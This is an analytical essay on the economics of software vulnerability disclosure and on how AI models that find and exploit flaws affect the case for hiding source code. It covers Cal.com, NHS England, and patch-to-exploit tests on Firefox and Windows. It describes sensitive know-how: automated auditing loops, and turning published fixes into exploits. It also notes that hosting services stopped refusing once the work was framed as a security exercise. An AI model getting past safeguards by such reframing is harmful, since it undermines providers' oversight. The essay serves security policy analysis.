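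In the extreme case, the defenders run no tests at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that in any such model, an attacker who invests something trivially beats a defender who invests nothing. The result is mathematically trivial, but many organisations that run old software are in roughly that defender's position.

The number of flaws and how hard each is to find also matter. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who doesn't care which flaw he gets will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, so there is only about a one in a thousand chance that he has fixed the attacker's. Openness hurts the defender here. If it makes flaws ten times faster to find (λ = 10), the attacker gets in after about 100 hours, while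 the defender's million hours still remove only about 1% of the flaws.

Anderson lists many other ways in which the symmetry breaks, and they don't all point in the same direction:

- Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which would give open systems a lower K.
- One discovery can lead to others. The processors that protect cash machine PINs had been around for some 20 years, and few people outside the payments industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
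- Vendors are slow. IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and one vendor to whom Anderson's team gave nine months' notice of a flaw spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.
- Fixing can backfire. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if flaws really are independent, disclosing and fixing one may do net harm, since patched software gets hardly any safer and unpatched software becomes trivial to attack.

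Rescorla's argument depends on how many machines stay unpatched and for how long, about which K/t has nothing to offer.

### Judging a particular release

Anderson's model applies to a whole program over the long run. Someone deciding whether to publish one flaw, one tool or one set of weights needs to know who will use it and what they could do without it.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) asks why soldiers keep secrets while programmers mock secrecy. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The first trespasser falls in, but the next has heard about it and walks round. Secrecy therefore works well against a one-time attack but badly when people can easily repeat attacks and tell each other about them, as they normally can with firewalls, packaged software and encryption. A hidden camera can stay secret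 through repeated attempts, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

In a 2004 exchange on a security mailing list, preserved in Aitel's *Security & Obscurity*, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as he needs to. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on somebody else's system. The same distinction separates downloaded models from hosted ones. The owner of a downloaded model can examine its refusals for as long as he likes, but a user of a hosted model can't examine the provider's monitoring as freely.

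Swire's finished article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, rates a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He calls the situation the Open Source paradigm if disclosure helps mainly defenders, the Military paradigm if it helps mainly attackers, Information Sharing if it helps both a great deal, and the Public Domain if it helps neither much. Most of the hard cases are in Information Sharing. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's commentary *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. The commentary still argues for publishing such code.

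Swire thinks open source advocates assume that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to third parties. He expects at least one of these assumptions to fail fairly often. There is some evidence against the first. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with those disclosed through limited channels, and reports that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further and raised the risk of a first attack. Disclosure can still be the better choice when a defender has many users, no private way to reach them and no authority to make them act. Snapshelf's maintainer is in that position with his forty thousand websites.

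The scheme's weakness is that it has no numbers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called an early draft "semi-mathematical" because its variables take only the values "high" and "low". Dario Amodei and the signers of Microsoft's letter could both accept Swire's matrix and still put open weights in different boxes.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break the two ratings down into questions that evidence might answer. For attackers, they ask whether the knowledge would have reached them anyway, through their own discovery or from each other, and whether they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have worked it out themselves. Who falls into the zone depends on what gets published. A scientific insight helps people who were close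 to reaching it themselves. Finished code helps less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A working exploit extends the zone to people with almost no skill, and a published toolchain presumably does something similar for whole classes of exploit.

To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many more people will now work on the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. They think software does well on these questions because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. They expected AI research to do worse because its misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can fix. For example, criminals had recently imitated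 a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can hardly stop trusting familiar voices. A model that searches for software flaws comes out of AI research, but those flaws can be patched, so Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about AI mostly doesn't apply to it, and their optimism about software holds wherever patches get installed.

Shevlane and Dafoe also disagree with the marginal-risk approach of Kapoor and colleagues on a point that is important for open weights. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the arguments that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that earlier work already contains most of it, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The marginal approach seems right for predicting what happens if one developer holds back while a rival's equivalent is already online. But a government writing a rule for all developers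 is in effect deciding for the whole field, so it should ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question.

Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This shows that the evidence was thin in early 2024, not that the dangers were small. Their own analysis of faked sexual images found a considerable marginal risk, so using the framework does not automatically clear open models. For automated vulnerability detection, they noted that attackers already had tools such as fuzzers and Metasploit, a free attack-testing kit. They weighed these tools against layered defences, bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), and defenders' better access to their own systems and ability to analyse signals from them at machine speed. They assumed that defenders would invest in the new tools and that better models would not dramatically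 change the balance. They warn that their framework covers only risks that people have already thought of.

### What cheap automated testing changes

In Anderson's terms, an AI model that searches for flaws is an easy source of tests. If it multiplies everyone's testing by a hundred, a and t both grow a hundredfold, and the attacker's chance, a/(a + t), stays the same. AI models can also lower λ if they read compiled code nearly as well as source. If λ falls from 10 to 2, an attacker whom the vendor had held to a 1 in 100,000 chance gets 1 in 20,000, and a maintainer who closes his code breaks even only if he was already doing half of the testing. AI testing therefore weakens the case for hiding code to the extent that it lowers λ.

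The system with a million rare flaws is different because enough testing can find almost all of them. If each side tests for a few million hours, the attacker is almost certain to find something the defender missed. After 20 billion hours of testing, the expected number of flaws left is a million × e^(−20), or 0.002, and an attacker who puts in the same number of hours will almost certainly find nothing. No human team could do that much testing, but machines might get closer. A joint increase in effort can therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later on. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied such joint increases in 2019, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* fairly objects that their result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. Programmers also keep adding new code, which brings new flaws, so testing never quite finds them all.

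Anderson assumed that somebody fixes each flaw as soon as it is found. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to think of a race. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has a defender who commits to a level of testing and response, and an attacker who then decides how hard to search. Each finds the flaw at a constant average rate, and a separate rate governs how fast the defender repairs the damage after a break-in. The calculation here keeps only the race and adds a delay D while users install the fix. If the attacker finds the flaw at rate α and the defender at rate m, the attacker gets there before users have the fix with probability

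1 − (m/(m + α)) × e^(−αD)

Suppose an attacker and a defender would each take 100 days on average to find a particular flaw. If the defender's fix reached users immediately, the attacker would find the flaw in time to exploit it half the time. If the fix takes 30 days to reach users, that chance rises to 63%. If both sides then get a model that searches ten times faster, but the fix still takes 30 days, it rises to 97.5%, even though the model speeds up both sides equally. If anything, these figures understate the attacker's chance, because they ignore the help that a published fix gives an attacker who hasn't found the flaw yet. Flaws that a maintainer finds before releasing the code are an exception, since users don't have to install a fix, and defenders should gain most from faster testing there.

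The other frameworks include this delay only as one item in a list. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how hard a solution is to spread and whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Faster search for flaws doesn't make solutions any easier to spread, but it does make attackers more likely to find the flaw on their own. Disclosure then does less harm, but it is also less useful unless it gets people to install the fix. An article on an LSE blog notes that disclosure may also help defenders less, relative to attackers, when the people responsible for protection are already overburdened.

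These figures measure only the chance of getting in, not the damage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean stability, the extent of damage and difficulty, among other things. He thinks it probably isn't very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. In the race with fast searching on both sides, a further doubling of the defender's search speed lowers the attacker's chance from 97.5% to 96.7%. Cutting the installation delay from 30 days to three lowers it to 63%.

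## Automated auditing and whether hiding source code helps

Whether hiding code protects a program depends largely on Anderson's λ, which is how many times longer it takes to find bugs without the source. The estimate he cited, between 3 and 5, dates from when testers were human. In the spring of 2026, the scheduling company Cal.com and England's health service decided that AI had made readable code too useful to attackers, and hid theirs. The British government considered the same threat and told its departments to keep publishing their code. None of the three published an estimate of λ for today's models.

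### How a model audits a program

Suppose a harness gives a model Snapshelf's repository and a place to run the code. The model reads the code to find where outside data enters. Strangers control the picture file, so the routine that reads it deserves more attention than the one that prints the help text. The model follows the stated width through each function that uses it and looks for assumptions in the code. The copying routine assumes that the stated width is the real one. So far this is only a guess, and models make wrong guesses much faster than people can check them.

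To test the guess, the harness builds a copy of Snapshelf in which the compiler adds a check around every memory access. This copy stops with an error as soon as it writes outside the memory it set aside. Without these checks, the tester might miss a small overrun that did no visible damage. The model then makes a picture file whose stated width is too small and runs the copy on it. If an earlier function rejects the file, the model reads that function, changes the file and tries again.

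When a file crashes the program, the harness repeats the test on a clean copy to rule out an accident, then removes duplicates. A hundred different files may crash Snapshelf because of the same missing comparison, and the maintainer needs only one report.

Teams in the British government built variations on this loop in 2026, in weekly sessions that the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. One team passed each public repository through six agents, each of which challenged the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a finding after it found a backup mechanism in place. Another team ran conventional scanners first, gave the model their results as leads, and had it try to combine separate weaknesses into an attack. A month of this across nine organisations cost £13,000 in model use, which many attackers could also afford.

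Someone without the source can attempt the same loop, but with less to go on:

| Step | With the source | With only the compiled program | With only a remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program | Names, comments and the record of past changes | Machine code, which tools can turn back into rough source without the original comments | Web pages, documentation and replies to requests |
| Guess where an assumption fails | Trace a value through every function | Trace it with more work and more mistakes | Infer the code from how the service behaves |
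| Build an instrumented copy | Yes, with errors that point to the exact line | Partly, by running the program under tools that watch its memory | No |
| Produce a crashing input | Unlimited attempts in private | Unlimited attempts in private | Every attempt reaches the owner, who may notice or block it |
| Confirm and remove duplicates | Compare the lines at fault | Compare places in the machine code | Compare replies, which are often ambiguous |

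The loop suits some flaws better than others. For example, nothing crashes when a booking service lets one customer open another's appointments. A model that can read the source code can spot the missing permission check, but an outsider can also find the flaw by changing a number in a request.

### CyberGym and unknown flaws

The best-known test of this kind of work is *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. In the main task, an agent gets the code from before the fix and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce a proof of concept. Other versions withhold the description, or add information about the patch to imitate an attack on an N-day.

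In the version of the benchmark published at the ICLR conference, the best combinations of model and toolchain succeeded about 20% of the time. A summary of Anthropic's own runs, with one attempt per flaw, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. On 26 August 2026 the security company TrendAI (2026) announced 97%, using seven models from four developers. The previous leader had reached 93.2% earlier that month. At 97%, only about 45 of the 1,507 flaws are left, too few to tell the best systems apart.

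An agent with that score can produce an input that triggers almost any flaw like these when given a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code. An attacker who has just read a security notice has much the same information, so CyberGym is most relevant to N-days, which are flaws that have already been disclosed.

This test is weaker evidence about unknown flaws, because the agent is given a description of each flaw, which somebody auditing new code would not have. The set also includes only flaws that somebody has already found, so it leaves out any that have so far been too hard to find. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) adds that many such tests use bugs with public write-ups, so a model may partly be repeating something from its training.

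CyberGym's main task also guarantees that there is a flaw to find, but most code doesn't contain a serious one. Suppose Snapshelf has 10,000 functions, of which ten have a serious flaw. A model that flags 97% of the bad functions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will produce about ten correct reports and a hundred wrong ones. The crash test can show which reports are correct for memory errors like Snapshelf's, but not for a missing permission check.

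The newer *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether agents can find, prove and patch 920 flaws in 139 projects, though people had already discovered these flaws too. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses 898 cases to test whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The security lab Irregular went further with FrontierCyber, described by Help Net Security, which gives a model a real phone, database or online service with its defences on and no planted bugs, and records how far the model gets. Irregular estimates each target's difficulty beforehand, partly from how much of the code the model can see.

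Audits provide more direct evidence. The British teams found flaws that the departments had not known about, including critical ones, in code that had been public all along. But audits can't show what share of the flaws the model finds, because nobody knows how many it missed.

### Why Cal.com closed its code

Cal.com makes software for booking meetings and sells a hosted version. On 14 April 2026, after five years as an open-source company, it made its production code private. The repository had about 41,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) and 947 contributors, according to Sharma (2026), *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse*.

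Cal.com's chief executive explained the decision in a post on the company's site (Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*). He wrote that exploiting an application used to take a skilled hacker a great deal of time, whereas anyone can now point an AI at public code and scan it systematically. He compared publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", and cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in the kernel of BSD, a free operating system, and for which it had produced working exploits within hours. His company held customers' data and did not want to take that risk. He told ZDNet, "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company" (quoted in Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*). The company left hobbyists an open version called Cal.diy, and Pumfleet hoped to reopen the main product one day.

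His most interesting reason is that the new AI security products each found different vulnerabilities, so the company could not tell when it had found them all. That weakens the defender's advantage of searching first, since an attacker can find a vulnerability by using a tool the defender didn't run. But a company with closed code has the same problem, and fewer outsiders can run other tools on its code.

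In January, Gecko Security had published flaws in Cal.com's hosted service that allowed complete account takeover and exposed millions of bookings. Sharma cites this against the company, because an AI tool found the flaws and they needed repair whether or not the code was public. But 947 contributors had not caught the flaws, which gives Pumfleet some support.

Many people doubted that security was the real motive, and commenters suspected that Cal.com wanted to stop rivals from using AI to rebuild its product from its code, or to push free users into paying. Sharma points to Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform as earlier cases of companies that restricted their code after building a community on it. No one has produced evidence of Cal.com's private reasons, and worry about either attackers or rivals would have led it to close the code.

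Sharma also quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argued that to harden a system, defenders must now spend more on AI searches than attackers will. This is close to Anderson's result, in which an attacker's chance of success depends on his share of all the testing. Users of an open project can share that cost, as Willison argued about libraries, but Cal.com now has to pay for all the searches of its private code itself.

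### The claim that open code is five to ten times easier to exploit

According to the ZDNet report on Slashdot, Cal.com also cited Huzaifa Ahmad, who runs the security firm Hex Security, as saying that applications with open code are "5-10x easier to exploit" than those without. The claim came with no method, and it is unclear what "easier" means.

The nearest thing to a source for the figure of five or ten is a guest post on Cal.com's blog from the day before the closure (Ahmad, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*), though the post does not contain that figure. Ahmad reports that Hex's agents detected about 20% more vulnerabilities with source code than without it, on a public set of test applications from the company XBOW.

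A gain of 20% could still mean a larger difference in speed, because the last few flaws take most of the effort to find. If all the flaws are equally hard to find, and the agents found 30% of them without the source and 36% with it, the source made the search about 1.25 times as fast. If they found 80% without it and 96% with it, the search was twice as fast. For the search to be five times as fast, they would have had to find about 83% without the source and practically all of them with it. Ahmad does not give the starting rate, so his measurement fits almost any λ above about 1.2. Even finding flaws five times as fast would not make an application five times easier to exploit, because exploitation also depends on how fast the owner fixes them.

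Ahmad has a commercial interest in the matter. *Hex Security*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes a business that sells AI agents to run continuous penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's own systems, and his post recommends continuous testing. This gives him a reason to alarm companies whether their code is open or closed, and he alarms both. He writes that closed source doesn't make anyone safe by default, because a determined attacker can get in without the code. Although Cal.com cites him, he therefore offers little support for closing the code as a remedy.

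### NHS England and the government's answer

NHS England, which runs much of the health service, had published its software so that other organisations could build on it. In late April 2026 it told staff that all repositories had to be private by default from 11 May. Teams that wanted an exemption had to apply by 6 May and show an "explicit and exceptional need". Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* reports that NHS England feared public repositories would reveal design decisions, configuration details and context as well as code, and that models such as Mythos could take in this information at scale. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the effect of new AI models.

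NHS England may have acted on more than headlines. Kimmich and John write in OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) that the closures came after Project Glasswing participants reported vulnerabilities to NHS England, and that NHS England published no threat model and held no public consultation. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser to health services, called the move a sensible temporary step but expected a published assessment and a funded plan to follow.

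Terence Eden, who once led work on open technology for the NHS, objected in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that most of the repositories the NHS hid held data sets, internal tools, guidance and page designs that could not realistically lead to a breach. He also pointed out that the NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app without a security incident. That app received unusual care, and today's AI models did not exist then, so it is poor evidence about neglected code. His first point is stronger, because it means a blanket rule hid much that was useless to attackers.

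On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the science and technology ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which addressed NHS England's argument without naming the organisation. They accept that source code reduces attackers' uncertainty and speeds up their analysis, perhaps increasingly so with AI. But they call this advantage "usually incremental" compared with whether flaws exist and how quickly teams fix them, because attackers can already probe running services, fuzz them and analyse compiled programs. They add that closing code makes teams feel less urgency about fixing it, stops outside reviewers from helping, and makes the code hard to publish again after years of private changes.

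Departments should therefore keep their code open by default. A team that wants to close any of it has to identify the attacker, what publication would give them, and a realistic path to harm, and then renew the exception periodically. Every public repository needs an owner, a way to report flaws, automatic scanning, deadlines for fixes, and no passwords or keys in the code. If a team can't manage this, the department should find staff for it or retire the system rather than hide the code.

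"Usually incremental" is the officials' judgement, and they give no measurement to support it. It also depends on departments following the rules, and many have not. Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026) reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane scanned 349 public repositories from 33 public bodies, using ordinary Claude models on a laptop, and found flaws in about two-thirds of them. More than 100 of the flaws were serious. "It's all daft stuff," he said, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working credential on GitHub for 18 months. Publication made a very large difference in that case, because the credential gave access to the agency's entire Microsoft 365 system. The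 agency removed the danger within 20 minutes of his report and said nobody had stolen any data.

NHS England has not changed course. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), written for the Free Software Foundation Europe, reports that at least 152 repositories from four NHS-related organisations have disappeared from public view since the start of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories have disappeared since May, including code for vaccinations and screening. The Government Digital Service had warned that closure could become a "one-way door", but it seems unable to prevent these closures. Kimmich and John blame NHS England's independence and inconsistent enforcement of the government's standards.

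### Programs on users' machines

Closing the source protects a program less when customers install it, because an attacker can test the compiled copy in private. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found zero-days in both open-source and closed-source software with little human guidance, according to a summary of the cyber section of its system card. Keeping the source private therefore delays attackers, and the delay shrinks as models get better at reading machine code. It also hides only the company's own code, so attackers can still read any open-source libraries in the product.

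Anthropic has given closed software some extra protection by policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, allows users at every access level to look for vulnerabilities in source code with the model, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs "more commonly used offensively". Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's explanation that finding bugs in source code is a core part of developing software securely. SecurityWeek reports that penetration testing and writing exploits also remain blocked, and that in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the requests that the filters catch.

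The rule treats having the source as a rough sign that someone is working on their own program. This is reasonable for closed software, since few outsiders have the source, but it is a poor guide for Snapshelf, because an attacker can download the code and make the same request as the maintainer. Closing the code therefore gives a vendor some protection against attackers who depend on Opus 5 and can't get around its filters, but none against attackers with an open-weight model. The rule also hinders a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought.

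### Services that run elsewhere

Cal.com has a better case than most companies for hiding its source code, because its main product runs on its own servers, where the company can log, slow or block an attacker's requests.

The best models still struggle in these conditions. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests them on 100 private web applications with no source code or hints, and counts an application as solved only when the agent completes four stages of an attack. In the results of 25 November, Claude Opus 5 solved 22, and Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each. These scores are far below the 97% on CyberGym, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the missing source code. A fair test would run the same models on the same 100 applications with the source code provided.

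Many flaws in hosted services are also visible from outside. Hex's agents tested live systems at 28 companies, and the most common flaw Ahmad reports, with 177 cases, let a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier. Another 105 findings were pages or functions that should have required a login but didn't. ControlPlane found an administrator's key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads from a Scottish government data site, so making the repository private would not have hidden the key.

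Hiding server code probably slows attackers down, especially when a flaw is deep in the program and leaves few traces in its replies. But the owner loses outside reviewers and finds it harder to arrange audits. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that teams could share published code with AI companies after minimal extra review, because the code had already passed checks for publication. The Centre plans to extend its audits to closed code next.

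Making a repository public can also open a new route of attack. The government teams found a public repository where a stranger could post a crafted comment on a proposed change and make the project's automated build system run the stranger's commands. Making the repository private would have kept strangers out, but fixing the automation stopped the attack without hiding any code.

### Code that others have already copied

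Cal.com and NHS England both closed code that had been public for years. Eden had helped to back up every NHS repository before the deadline, and the licences allow anyone to republish the code. Nesbitt-Smith thinks the worst outcome would be for departments to close their repositories without fixing the flaws first, because attackers probably already have copies and the closure would draw attention to weak points. Closing a repository also doesn't disable a leaked key, which works until its owner cancels it.

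Closing the source protects a program more as the live version diverges from the public copies. If a company replaces a fifth of its code every year, an old copy will still match about half of the live program after three years. Pumfleet says that Cal.com's production code had already diverged significantly from the public version, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data, which are among the parts attackers would most like to read. Cal.com can therefore expect some protection fairly soon, provided that the flaws in Cal.diy are not also in the product it sells. An NHS tool that nobody is rewriting gets very little protection, because its archived copy stays accurate.

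## How published fixes become attacks

Cal.com and NHS England hid their code to make flaws harder to find, but an attacker who starts from a published fix can skip most of that search.

### From a fix to an exploit

To build an attack from Snapshelf's fix, an attacker has to make a picture file with a false width that reaches the faulty routine in the old version, then turn the crash into control of the server. In a large project, the attacker first has to notice that one change among hundreds is a security fix.

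Researchers automated part of the process of turning patches into attacks long before language models. In 2008, David Brumley and three colleagues built a system that compared a program before and after a patch, looked for checks the patch had added, and calculated an input that would fail them. It worked on patches for five Microsoft programs. They warned that sending out updates in stages gave whoever received the patch first a chance to attack people who didn't have it yet.

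For most attackers, though, patch diffing remained slow, specialist work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks. Of 25 such flaws that the security company Mandiant examined in 2020, 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. These delays gave administrators time to test an update before installing it.

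A specialist with a model can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster. Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, had a working exploit 30 minutes after downloading the changes from several security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand has more than a decade of experience, so we can't infer from his result what a beginner could do.

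### Fixes that are public before the release

Snapshelf's fix was public for a week before the release, and larger open projects can take longer because they test many changes together. The median wait was 19 days for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. A company with closed code usually doesn't have this wait, because customers and attackers receive the fix on the same day.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tries to hide the purpose of security fixes in its public code by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla also keeps its internal reports on fixed flaws private until most users have updated. But anyone can still read the changed lines.

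Packaging by other organisations can delay a fix further. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an attacker target some servers without logging in. The four-line fix makes the kernel wait until every process has finished reading a piece of memory before releasing it, and a programmer who understands the fix more or less understands the flaw. The kernel's developers fixed their supported versions in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable.

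AI has also increased the number of fixes that attackers can study. Mozilla's developers have used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for flaws since February, and have released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use the fixes to exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found. Attackers with weaker models can therefore benefit from the defenders' stronger models until users install the fixes.

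### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of the work a model can do alone. They began with 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs the JavaScript code in web pages, because real attacks on browsers often start there. The patches came out in Firefox 148 and 149, in February and March 2026.

The model worked on an isolated Linux machine with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. It received the published change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two builds of the JavaScript engine that reported memory errors, one from before the fix and one from after. The researchers withheld the security notice and the original bug report. They also removed the regression test, which developers add to check that a flaw stays fixed. Such a test often triggers the flaw in the old version, so an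 attacker who finds it in the public code has an easier job than the model had.

A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old build and not the new one. Six models had three attempts each at every patch. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. These times are for the fastest attempt at each patch, so an attacker would have to run all the attempts in parallel to match them. The researchers then gave the best three models 50 attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, and the other two did so on one each.

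The next task was to turn a crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file JavaScript can't normally reach, and that worked only on the old build. Mythos Preview did this for eight of the flaws within about 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. Opus 4.8 managed two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. Mozilla had published the fix for that first flaw 18 days before users could install it in Firefox 148. The researchers ran their test months later, but someone with Mythos Preview in February could have had a working exploit for nearly all of those 18 days.

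For the Windows half, the researchers chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model got the compiled files from before and after each fix, a rough reconstruction of the source, a list of the changed functions, Microsoft's public table of function names, and the security notice. It could test its code on a live copy of Windows Server 2025.

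Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, the first after 31 minutes and all within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then produced eight full exploit chains that gave an ordinary user complete control. The chains cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model produced one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full chain for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

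Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 86% of the flaws and Firefox with 78%, but these similar rates don't show that hiding the Windows source made no difference. The model had the security notice, which names the type of flaw, only for Windows. The final tasks also covered different stages of an attack. The Firefox exploits got code running from inside the JavaScript engine, which the researchers ran without the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits started with an attacker who could already run code on the machine. To measure the effect of hiding the source, Microsoft could give the model the same Windows flaws with the source code.

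The researchers had switched off their models' safeguards, and in June few attackers could have repeated the best results. The public models did much worse, producing at most two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

By October people could attempt something similar with a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment with GLM-5.3 by the research group Epoch AI. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker, Epoch AI gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public on the day that version was released. KIberblick adds that the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then gave it no more help. The model picked out the security fixes itself, despite Mozilla's bland descriptions.

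It had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 for each one.

The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, because the researchers also paid for preliminary tests and for an offline environment that contained only what had been public on each date. A real attacker working at the time would not need to recreate those past conditions and could avoid some of that expense, but would still have to build and test a working setup.

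Published fixes were not enough for every attack. In one attempt, the model used a fix for a memory flaw to gain the ability to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other defences still kept it from the file, so it had to add several more stages. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which, according to KIberblick, the model found again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The experiment therefore measured zero-day discovery as well as patch diffing, and later versions might be considerably harder to attack.

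Epoch AI's similar attempts against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kumari reports that Anthropic researchers had some success on Chrome with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. They gave the model public information about one recently disclosed flaw and another known one, and it combined them into an exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention. It may have succeeded where Epoch AI's attempts failed because it didn't have to pick its own flaws from fixes that were still waiting for release.

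GLM-5.3's 12 hours and Mythos Preview's one hour are not comparable, because GLM-5.3 had to choose the fix and reach a file on the user's computer, while Mythos Preview was told which change to study and attacked only the JavaScript engine. Access to models that could do this kind of work changed between June and October. Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos Preview. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through hosting services, none of which refused after it described the work as a security exercise. If they had refused, Epoch AI could have run the model itself.

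### How long users stay exposed

The damage from a fast exploit depends on how many machines still run the old version when the exploit is ready. Suppose a browser maker publishes a fix in its open code, and after the release, half of the machines still on the old version update every 24 hours. The attacker has an exploit 12 hours after the fix appears, which is GLM-5.3's fastest time. The table gives the share of machines still vulnerable for three release dates.

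| Time since the fix became public | Released at once | Released after 7 days | Released after 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (exploit ready) | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 48 hours | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 168 hours (7 days) | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 192 hours (8 days) | 0.4% | 50% | 100% |
| 456 hours (19 days) | almost none | 0.02% | 100% |
| 480 hours (20 days) | almost none | 0.01% | 50% |
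| Average time a machine is exposed to the exploit | 1 day | 8 days | 20 days |

The last row adds up the vulnerable share of machines over time, starting when the exploit is ready. If the exploit is ready before the release, the total is the time between the two plus H/ln 2, where H is the time it takes half of the remaining machines to update. When H is 24 hours, H/ln 2 is about 35 hours.

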